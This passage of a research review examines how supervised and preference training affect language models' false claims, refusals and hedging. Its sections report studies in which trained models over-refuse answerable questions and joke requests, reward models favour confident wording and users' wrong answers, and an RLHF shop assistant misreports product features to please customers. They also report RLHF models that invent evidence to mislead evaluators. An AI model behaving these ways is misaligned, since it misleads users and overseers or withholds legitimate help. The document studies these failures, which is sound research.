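| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | False claims | Supported share | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| Written by the base model (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
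| Written by the base model, checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Original, least certain claims cut (from UNIT) | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

Cutting the least certain claims removed about a third of the false claims from the biographies and almost none of the true ones. Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the false claims but also half of the true ones. The better method depends on how much harm a false claim does compared with the value of a true one.

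The differences were smaller on WildHalu, a set of 500 subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 76.6% to 84.2%, but the model refused 55 times and made about a quarter fewer supported claims. Cutting uncertain claims instead raised the share to 81.2% and again kept the number of supported claims about the same.

### How refusals inflate FActScore

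FActScore is an average over all 500 people, and Becker and colleagues count a refusal as 100% supported. A model that refused every request would therefore get a perfect score. To find the average score, x, of the 248 biographies that the Recall Rewrite model did write, we can solve

(252 × 100 + 248 × x) / 500 = 76.4

which gives x = 52.4. The same calculation gives 33.6 for the model trained on the original answers. The improvement is then about 19 points instead of 42. If refusals scored 0 instead of 100, Recall Rewrite would score 26.0 and ordinary fine-tuning 33.3, reversing their order.

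Even 19 points overstates how much better the model writes, because it declined to write about the more difficult people. For the 248 people whom both models wrote about, the supported share was about 49% after ordinary fine-tuning and 56% after Recall Rewrite. So roughly 12 points of the table's 20-point rise in supported share come from declining the other requests, and 8 come from better biographies.

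Most of the refusals were still reasonable. The Recall Rewrite model declined to describe 252 people. The ordinary model wrote biographies of 248 of them, and in 224 of those biographies fewer than 40% of the claims were true. One described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision. Only one of the 248, on the Brazilian politician Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was at least 70% true. The refusals on WildHalu were less often reasonable. Eight of the 55 concerned subjects that the ordinary model described mostly correctly, and all 21 of its claims about one of these, the blood thinner Lovenox, were true.

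Recall Rewrite doesn't prevent fabrication when the model does answer. When asked about the Pokémon Glaceon, the Recall Rewrite model invented wings for it and made 15 false claims, while the ordinary model made four.

### Changing only the share of known claims

Recall Rewrite removes unfamiliar claims and adds refusals, and either change could explain the results. Becker and colleagues therefore trained three copies of Qwen 3 4B on the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals in each training set. The answers contained only known facts in the first set, equal numbers of known and unknown facts in the second, and only unknown facts in the third. Claims that needed no knowledge stayed in all three sets.

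| Known share of the facts in training | Biographies refused (of 500) | Supported claims | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

This is close to the direct test that the studies of forgetting lacked. All three copies were trained on the same number of refusals, about 15% of their examples, but only the copy trained on known facts often declined to write a biography. In a separate test, it was also better than the other two at declining unanswerable questions. This is the best evidence so far for Schulman's argument that unfamiliar facts teach a model to answer without a basis, since forgetting alone wouldn't explain why the other copies almost stopped declining.

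The result comes from one small model and one dataset. The answers in the three sets also differed in length, averaging 16.5, 13.8 and 12.6 claims, because unknown claims were rarer. The harm did not grow steadily with the share of unknown facts, since the supported share was nearly the same with 50% unknown facts as with none.

The refusals in the training data matter too. When the researchers kept the rewritten answers but cut the refusals from 302 to 100, the model declined only 66 biographies, and the share of its claims that were supported fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. A much simpler method, cutting uncertain claims, had reached a slightly higher share, 45.1%, and produced about 70% more supported claims. With the refusals still at 100, two stricter rules for what counts as known raised Recall Rewrite's share to between 49% and 50%, but the biographies had over a third fewer supported claims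 than with the simpler method.

Recall Rewrite had a similar but smaller effect on Olmo 3 7B. The share of claims in its biographies that were supported rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, but refusals rose from 3 to 120 and the number of supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730. The finished assistant that Olmo's developers built from the same base model scored higher than the Recall Rewrite model on biographies (51.8%) but lower on WildHalu (78.5% against 82.7%).

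### Refusing too much

UnknownBench has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so it can measure over-refusal. Each cell in the table below gives the share of questions that Qwen 3 4B declined, first after ordinary fine-tuning and then after Recall Rewrite. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Unanswerable questions based on | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
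|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Ordinary questions with nouns replaced by invented ones | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

The model declined more questions of both kinds. The share of questions it handled correctly rose by three to four points on two of the tests and fell by two points on the third, so most of the change came from refusing more often rather than from choosing better which questions to refuse.

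General ability changed little. The average score on tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions fell from 69.8 to 68.9. The largest drop, from 57.5% to 54.3%, was in instruction following and was due entirely to refusals. The model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and similar writing. When asked for a joke about a man who works at the US tax agency, it replied that it had insufficient information.

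The model probably learned this from mistakes in the rewritten data. GPT-5 mini had replaced answers to requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!" with refusals. In 114 of the 302 refusals, it had removed at most a quarter of the claims that needed knowledge, and in seven it had removed none. A rule against GPT-5 mini writing a refusal when it has removed no claims would prevent the worst of these mistakes, but it wouldn't stop the model from refusing factual questions it could answer.

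### The cost of estimating what a model knows

Recall Rewrite cost $44 in GPT-5 mini fees, or about 1.3 cents per training example, plus the computing needed to run the base model. At that rate, the fees for a million examples would be about $13,000. Becker and colleagues think large training sets will need a cheaper method, but a developer who spends millions on training might find that cost acceptable.

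A new base model needs a new estimate of what it knows, because it will know different facts. About two-thirds of the fees went to splitting answers into claims and writing questions, and a developer could reuse that work. The new model would still have to answer all the questions, and GPT-5 mini would have to judge its replies and rewrite the answers again.

Errors in the estimates also cause useful detail to be lost. About a fifth of the claims that Recall Rewrite removed had no contradicting replies, but too few replies clearly supported them. It also removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the ten replies had the right year, but three questions got a reply that named the wrong city. Recall Rewrite kept a nearly identical claim because the questions about it mentioned the previous capital, Kraków.

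Training itself also makes the estimates less accurate. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) graded about 169,000 facts with Gekhman's method, fine-tuned Qwen2 7B only on those graded MaybeKnown, and then graded all the facts again. About 31% of the WeaklyKnown facts had moved to a better grade, even though the model hadn't trained on them, and 21% of the HighlyKnown facts had moved down. Random variation between tests explains some but not all of these changes.

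Li and colleagues added a second round of training on the facts that had become MaybeKnown, mixed with some well-known ones to limit forgetting. They report that the model acquired 24% more knowledge in this round. A developer who filters the data only once, before training starts, may therefore discard facts that the model could have learned more safely later.

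## What human raters and reward models prefer

Improving the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning doesn't change what preference training rewards. If raters or reward models favour confident wording, preference training could still teach an assistant to stop expressing uncertainty. Researchers can check for this bias before training an assistant by having the raters or reward models score answers that differ only in how confident they sound.

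### Plain, emphatic and hedged wording

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, first collected the phrases models use to express certainty and doubt. They asked nine models available in 2023 to say how certain they were of their answers, read the responses and wrote search patterns for the phrases they found. They checked samples of 100 by hand and revised the patterns until more than 90% of the labels were right. The final list had 76 expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", and 105 of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe".

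They then used 30 common phrasings to test a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant on questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Given the gap between plain and hedged statements, the usual formula for converting scores into preferences predicts that people would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time.

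Human raters showed a much weaker preference. In four datasets used to train this reward model, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters disfavour doubt but don't favour certainty.

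Some of the penalty for hedging may be justified. The nine models were right 32% of the time when they hedged and 53% of the time when they expressed certainty. If the texts in the preference data followed a similar pattern, raters who judged only accuracy would reject hedged texts more often. Hedging also deserves a lower score when the model knows the answer, because it gives the user a needless reason to doubt the answer.

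A reward model that favours plain statements still has a drawback, because users take such statements as certain. In a separate test, 25 people saw only the opening words of an answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

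### Confidence scores attached to answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, varied the confidence stated after an answer while keeping the answer fixed. They took pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each response, with a prompt explaining the scale. They then compared each response with a high score (7 to 10) to the same response with a low one (0 to 3).

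The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version of a response above the low-confidence version, whether the response was the better or the worse of the pair. When the worse response had the high confidence number and the better one had the low number, the models picked the worse response much more often than they did without the numbers. An assistant trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as reward scores, had the same bias.

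RewardBench's "worse" responses aren't always false, so this tests quality more than truth. But because the two versions were otherwise identical, it rules out the possibility that Zhou's counts only reflect other differences between confident and uncertain responses. Leng and colleagues also note that preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models had probably learned a more general preference for confidence.

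### Reward models in 2026

The bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models, including Skywork Llama 8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They used questions from four tests of knowledge and reasoning and wrote each answer either plainly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

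A reward model that can answer the questions should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. The first two columns of figures below should therefore be close to 100%. The ranges cover the four tests.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scored above plain wrong answer | Hedged right answer scored above plain wrong answer | Average accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
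|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 27–39% | 32–46% | 9 points |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 2–10% | 24–32% | 31 points |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 3–24% | 47–63% | 23 points |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 6–63% | 35–78% | 23 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1–10% | 27–67% | 27 points |

The first row is the model Zhou and colleagues used. It penalized hedging least of the five, but in a separate test of school mathematics it was no better than chance at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The more capable models were more biased against hedging.

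The penalty for hedging also hardly depended on whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly. When Skywork Llama 8B ranked the unhedged answers correctly, it scored the right answer higher without the hedge 93 to 100% of the time, which is reasonable. When it ranked them incorrectly, the figure was still 87 to 100%.

The audit gives less support to the idea that reward models favour long answers. The OpenAssistant model favoured them, but the four newer models were less likely to pick a correct mathematics solution over a wrong one when the correct solution was padded. AllenAI Llama 8B's accuracy fell from 81% to 56%. Developers had tried to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

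Fein and colleagues also selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. All five models rewarded a form of misreporting, favouring the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

Neither this audit nor Leng's compared a bare "I don't know" with a confident wrong answer. A hedged answer still contains an answer, so the penalty for giving none could be larger or smaller than the penalty for hedging.

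### Judges and raters who can check the facts

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of human raters. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five such judges on short factual answers. Hedging changed their verdicts even though they had the reference answer to check against. GPT-4o accepted 93% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain but only 74% when they were hedged. For Llama 3 8B, the figure fell from 95% to 48%. But it fell only three percentage points for Llama 3 70B and rose two for GPT-4 Turbo.

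Hedging barely affected the judgments of people given the same reference answers. Nine annotators judged three versions of 100 answers, and were 87.3% accurate on the plain and emphatic versions and 87.0% accurate on the hedged ones. But they judged only correctness, so a rater could accept both the plain and hedged versions as correct and still prefer the plain one.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gives more direct evidence that being able to check matters. Participants read exchanges in which one partner told another where to place a puzzle piece, then judged whether the second partner had done it correctly. They accepted 78% of the wrong moves when they had only a generic confirmation to go on, but 30% when they could see the board. Hedged messages reduced the figure to 36% without the board, almost as much as seeing the board did.

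Raters often can't check answers, or don't have time to. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators under time pressure rely more on superficial features, and that forcing them to choose hides their uncertainty. It recommends letting them answer "cannot judge" without a penalty. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators preferred more assertive answers and that assertiveness distorted how they marked errors. This can be reconciled with Zhou's finding that raters don't favour certainty, because an answer can be more assertive simply by hedging less.

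The best evidence on outright refusals comes from users. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with prewritten answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Half of the answers were true and half were false, and most participants also saw two or four refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response, including refusals, from 1 to 5. They also rated the accuracy of each answer.

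Participants recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. The published differences imply average satisfaction of about 3.8 for true answers and 3.0 for false ones. Bare refusals scored about 1.2. Giving a reason for refusing, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but made no clear difference when there were four.

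Refusing didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate either. Average satisfaction was 3.38 for the system that never refused and 3.21 for the one that explained its two refusals, even though half of the first system's answers were false. The difference was barely significant, but a developer who optimized for these ratings would have no reason to keep the refusals.

These were satisfaction ratings, not the comparisons used to train reward models. All the questions also had known answers, so every refusal withheld something a good assistant could have provided. Users might be more forgiving of a refusal if nobody knew the answer, or if they learned afterwards that the answer they would have received instead was false.

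### How a biased score could change a model

An audit can establish that a reward is biased, but not how much the bias will change an assistant. One reason is RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let β be its strength. If training reached the best possible trade-off, it would multiply the odds of a plain answer over an otherwise identical hedged one by

e^(score gap / β)

Suppose the starting model hedges half of its uncertain answers and hedging lowers the reward by one point. With β = 1, the trained model would hedge 27% of them. With β = 0.1, it would hedge about one in 22,000. Training usually stops before reaching these rates, so the effect also depends on how long training runs.

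The rest of the reward matters too. A large bonus for correct answers wouldn't by itself keep a model hedging, because the model can earn the bonus and avoid the penalty for hedging by giving the same answer without the hedge. It will keep hedging only if the reward scores a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one, by enough to outweigh the penalty for hedging when the answer is right. Audits use short, artificial pairs, while the answers a reward model compares during training differ in many other ways that may affect the score more than hedging does.

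### Correcting the scores

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The first, PPO-M, retrains an existing reward model on responses with confidence scores attached. For each pair, it minimizes

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

where R is the reward score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The first term teaches the reward model to score the better response higher when it comes with high confidence. The second teaches the opposite for the worse response.

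The other correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the stated confidence, scores the remaining answer and compares the result with a running average of recent scores. The adjusted reward is

r = q + 2(q − a)(s − 0.5)

where q is the score without the confidence statement, a is the running average and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 with 90% confidence and 0.8 with 10%.

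The table gives the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on six tests, measured by grouping answers by stated confidence. The models answered without first writing out their reasoning.

| Training method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 41 points | 40 points |
| Standard PPO, with prompts asking for confidence | 46 points | 41 points |
| PPO-M | 37 points | 33 points |
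| PPO-C | 33 points | 35 points |

Both corrections helped, with almost no change in average accuracy. Scores on a conversation test also stayed close to those of standard PPO. Asking for confidence without correcting the reward made calibration worse, which suggests that the bias carries over into the trained model.

However, the remaining errors were large, and the corrections mostly made the models less confident overall. The probability that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one averaged only 52 to 56% with standard PPO and with either correction, compared with 50% for random guessing. It rose in some cases when the models reasoned first, for example from 58% to 66% for Mistral 7B with PPO-M on a science test.

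A likely reason is that neither method checks whether a response is true. Both reward confidence in responses that raters or the reward model favour, so a convincing falsehood can still earn a higher reward when the model sounds sure. PPO-C also gives no incentive to state moderate confidence. Its reward is linear in the stated confidence, s, so the best choice is 100% if the expected score is above average and 0% if it is below.

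A version of PPO-M for DPO worked better. It reduced Mistral 7B's average calibration gap from 40 to 26 points and raised from 55% to 61% the chance that the model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. Training on the same extra response pairs without confidence scores reduced the gap to 32 points, so about half of the reduction came from the extra pairs. But that training didn't make the model better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

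Fein and colleagues corrected the reward model's internal activity instead. They averaged its final-layer activity over hedged answers, subtracted the average over plain ones, and removed the resulting direction from the activity before computing the score. This almost eliminated the average penalty for hedging in the four newer models, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

The corrected scores also depended more on whether the reward model ranked the plain answers correctly. With the correction, Skywork Llama 8B scored the right answer higher without the hedge 59 to 74% of the time when it ranked the plain answers correctly, and 23 to 51% of the time when it ranked them incorrectly. The reward model therefore already contained the information needed to reward hedging more selectively, although Fein and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the corrected scores. The same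 method failed for agreement with users, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

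## Models compared before and after preference training

Researchers measure how much preference training changes an assistant by comparing the same model before and after it. Training models to give answers that raters preferred or a reward model scored highly often led to more false statements, while training on answers ranked for accuracy usually led to fewer.

### Preferred answers beyond the model's knowledge

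In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B write more accurate biographies by training it on better examples. They had the base model write biographies with a retrieval system, which finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. This raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. They then trained models on biographies of 500 people and tested them, without retrieval, on another 183. The claim counts in the table are averages per biography.

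| Training | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on the model's own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| The same, then DPO towards the more accurate of its own biographies | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| SFT on retrieval-backed biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, then DPO towards retrieval-backed biographies over its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

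Direct preference optimization (DPO) towards the most accurate training answers produced the least accurate model. It added 11 false claims per biography and removed one correct claim, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the same answers did little damage. DPO helped when the model wrote both answers in each pair and FActScore was used to pick the better one, so the method itself wasn't the problem.

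Lin and colleagues attribute the damage to training on facts the model didn't know. Biographies of 500 people contain little about 183 others, but training on them can teach a model to write about those others as if it had looked them up. DPO may have done more harm than SFT because it also made the model less likely to produce the rejected answers, which were biographies it had written from its own knowledge.

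The retrieval-backed biographies weren't longer, at least for the test subjects. They contained about 35 claims on average, compared with 36 in the base model's, yet the model trained to prefer them included 48 in its own. The two kinds of biography may have differed in other ways, such as style, so the pilot doesn't prove that unfamiliar facts alone caused the damage.

### Longer answers with more false claims

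The full-scale experiment used Llama 2 70B and a wide range of instructions. Lin and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. For ordinary DPO, the fine-tuned model rated how well its own answers followed instructions, and these ratings determined which answer to prefer.

The last column below shows how often a judge model preferred each model's answers over the ordinary DPO model's on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. The other columns are again about biographies.

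| Model | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims | Preferred to ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with five example biographies in the prompt | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 | Not tested |
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27% |
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50% |
| FLAME's SFT | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 29% |
| FLAME's SFT and DPO | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51% |
| Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own assistant | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 | 66% |

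Ordinary DPO made the model much better at following instructions, but it also added about eight false claims per biography and only three or four correct ones. About 30% of the added claims were correct, compared with about 44% of the claims made before DPO. The biographies became 22% longer, and answers to general instructions became 64% longer. Lin and colleagues conclude that the reward favoured long, detailed answers, which led the model to make claims it had less basis for.

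The harm from ordinary DPO depended on the questions. On 241 factual instructions from AlpacaEval, it raised FActScore from 38.6 to 41.6. On FAVA, another set of knowledge questions, the score fell from 54.4 to 52.9, but the model added seven correct claims per answer and only one false claim. A longer answer can be an improvement if the model can add correct information. It is riskier for a little-known subject such as Marianne McAndrew. The ordinary DPO model's detailed biography of her contained many errors.

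SFT lowered the biography score by 8.4 points, and DPO lowered it by 2.4. Some of the SFT drop may come from format, since the base model had five example biographies to follow and made far fewer claims. Llama 2 Chat made over three times as many false claims as the base model, but the figures don't separate the effects of Meta's SFT from those of its preference training.

FLAME changes both SFT and DPO for instructions that call for facts. In SFT, the base model's own answers replace the human-written ones. In DPO, a second reward model scores several of the assistant's answers for accuracy by splitting them into claims and checking those against retrieved text. The researchers pair the most accurate answer with the least accurate, discard pairs whose answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction, and add the rest to the ordinary preference data.

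The model trained with FLAME made 6.5 fewer false claims and 1.3 more correct ones per biography than the model given ordinary training, and it was no worse at following instructions. Training on accuracy pairs alone, after ordinary SFT, gave a similar FActScore (47.1), but the judge preferred that model's answers only 41% of the time. Even with FLAME, the final model made twice as many false claims as the base model. FLAME's SFT half may not help every model, since it didn't help in Becker and colleagues' later comparison.

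### Training a shop assistant for immediate satisfaction

Liang and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF with a more extreme reward, immediate customer satisfaction. In their simulated shop, a customer sees only the prices of three products and asks an assistant about a feature, such as whether a phone supports 5G. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information about the cheapest product listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or didn't mention it.

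| Assistant's information | Said the feature was present | Expressed uncertainty | Said it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The last row shows misreporting, because the assistant had been given the correct answer. The middle row is closer to fabrication, because the assistant had no information about the feature and training replaced most of its expressions of uncertainty with a claim that would please the customer.

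To find out whether the model had become confused about the products, Liang and colleagues used their measure of misreporting, the Bullshit Index. It is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the model's probabilities and its assertions:

r = (a − d)/s × √(q(1 − q))

Here a is the average probability the model puts on the statements it asserts, and d is the average for those it denies. s is the spread of all the probabilities, and q is the share of statements the model asserts.

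Suppose a model asserts half of the statements, with a = 0.8, d = 0.2 and s = 0.35. Then r is 0.86 and the index is 0.14. Now suppose training makes the model assert 90% of the statements without changing any of its probabilities, so that a falls to 0.52 and d rises to 0.32. The index rises to 0.83. A model that consistently asserted the opposite of what it considered likely would have an r near −1 and a low index, so detecting systematic lying requires the sign of r.

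RLHF raised the index by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.36. Liang and colleagues read this as misreporting because the model's claims had become less closely tied to its probabilities, while the probabilities themselves did not seem much less accurate. However, the index partly depends on the table. If a model says yes to almost everything, q approaches 1, which moves r towards zero.

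The training also made true statements more misleading, a harm that a count of false claims would miss. Liang and colleagues estimated how much different kinds of language reduced the value of customers' purchases. The loss associated with selective truths, such as mentioning a fund's strong returns but not its risks, nearly doubled after RLHF.

These results show what a short-sighted reward can do, but they don't show what ordinary preference training usually does. The reward measured satisfaction at the time of the conversation, so the assistant wasn't penalized if the product later disappointed the customer. Both models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. RLHF raised the frequency of four kinds of misleading language by 27 to 58% in the shop, but by only 8 to 10% across 2,400 scenarios with other assistant roles.

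### More convincing but not more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used more ordinary rewards and tested the results on people. One model read long passages, chose between two answers to a question about each, and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. Both had about 7 billion parameters and had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

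For the reading task, the researchers trained with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward depended on whether each program passed its two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgments. The last column covers only the questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF.

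| Task and reward | Change in evaluators' approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6 points | 41% → 65% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9 points | 47% → 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14 points | 30% → 48% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading answers and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF than on those written before it, so they hadn't simply become careless.

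The reading models invented supporting evidence both before and after RLHF, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one answer after RLHF, the model defended a wrong claim about open-access journals with invented quotations full of statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Wen and colleagues didn't count how often each model invented evidence, so their comparison doesn't show whether fabrication became more common after RLHF.

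They also ran a control with a perfect reward, given only to correct answers and to programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, while evaluators became only slightly more likely to accept wrong answers. The main problem was therefore that convincing errors could earn a reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But the perfect reward didn't make the reading model's arguments good, because it scored only the final choice. Evaluators often found these arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure.

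### InstructGPT's mixed record

InstructGPT is often cited as evidence that RLHF reduces fabrication. Ouyang and colleagues report that it made up information in 21% of answers to tasks such as summarizing, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI's 2022 announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives InstructGPT a rate slightly below 21% and also includes figures for the model after SFT alone.

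| | GPT-3 | After SFT | After SFT and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with made-up information | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

On the first measure, SFT produced nearly all the improvement and RLHF reversed part of it. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, SFT barely changed the score and RLHF nearly doubled it. Neither measure tests recall of obscure facts, where Lin and colleagues found the most harm.

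The InstructGPT paper also describes an example of preference training encouraging hedging. When asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such answers arose partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what is known. If they are right, the penalty for hedging found in later reward models comes from particular data and instructions and is not an inevitable result of RLHF. When the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF models were better than GPT-3 at avoiding confident falsehoods.

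RLHF didn't teach the model to challenge every false assumption. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories before adding that no hard scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few questions with false assumptions.

### Preference training for accuracy

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues used DPO to reward accuracy directly. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write ten biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, they marked the one with the higher estimated accuracy as preferred, without needing human ratings.

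They estimated accuracy in two ways. The first was FActScore. The second used only the model's own consistency:

1. GPT-3.5 splits an answer into claims.
2. It turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
3. The base model answers the question 20 times.
4. The claim's score is the share of replies in the largest group of matching answers.
5. The whole answer's score is the average over its claims.

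The second method doesn't check whether the most common reply agrees with the original claim. If an answer described Yo-Yo Ma as a flutist and the model replied "cello" all 20 times, the claim would still get a perfect score. The method therefore favours topics on which the model gives consistent answers, which are more often topics it has learned about.

The best error rates at this size were 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's for biographies and 40% lower for medical answers. Llama 2 Chat was trained with a different procedure, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. Compared with the same model after SFT, which is a fairer baseline, training on FActScore rankings gave more correct claims and fewer false ones on both tasks. Training on the model's own consistency came close to improving both counts.

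FActScore both ranked the training answers and graded the final ones, so the first result could partly reflect training towards the test measure. The second method avoids this problem and adds no outside facts, so its near-success suggests that preference training can make better use of information a model already has. Both methods trained models for narrow tasks, and Lin and colleagues found that a similar accuracy-only approach made a general assistant worse at following instructions.

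### Correcting ordinary preference data

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) corrected a general preference dataset instead. GPT-4o mini labelled each answer as factual or hallucinated. If only the preferred answer was hallucinated, the researchers reversed the pair. They also had a model create false answers by inserting two or three plausible errors into correct ones.

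Their method, F-DPO, also trains harder on pairs in which only the preferred answer is factual. For these pairs it minimizes

−log σ(β(m − λ))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), m is how far training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, and β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. Ordinary DPO has λ = 0, while F-DPO uses λ = 100. If β is 0.1 and m has reached 50, a pair has less than 1% of its maximum influence on training under ordinary DPO, but more than 99% under F-DPO.

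The researchers started from seven finished assistants, not base models, and measured the share of answers that GPT-4o mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. For five of the models, they tested the effect of reversing pairs without the extra penalty.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | Ordinary DPO, pairs reversed | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
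| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | Not tested | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | Not tested | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, by one to six points, and reduced it in the other two. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO in every model, although it left Gemma 2 2B slightly worse than before training.

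Its most striking result, the fall from 42.4% to 8.4% in Qwen 3 8B, is hard to interpret. The judge also rated 49% of this model's answers before training as inadequate, compared with 3% for Qwen 2.5 14B. On AlpacaEval, only 4% of Qwen 3 8B's answers were inadequate and 1.7% contained hallucinations. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fixing poor answers to the main test's prompts rather than from inventing fewer facts. On AlpacaEval, F-DPO raised the model's hallucination rate to 3.0%.

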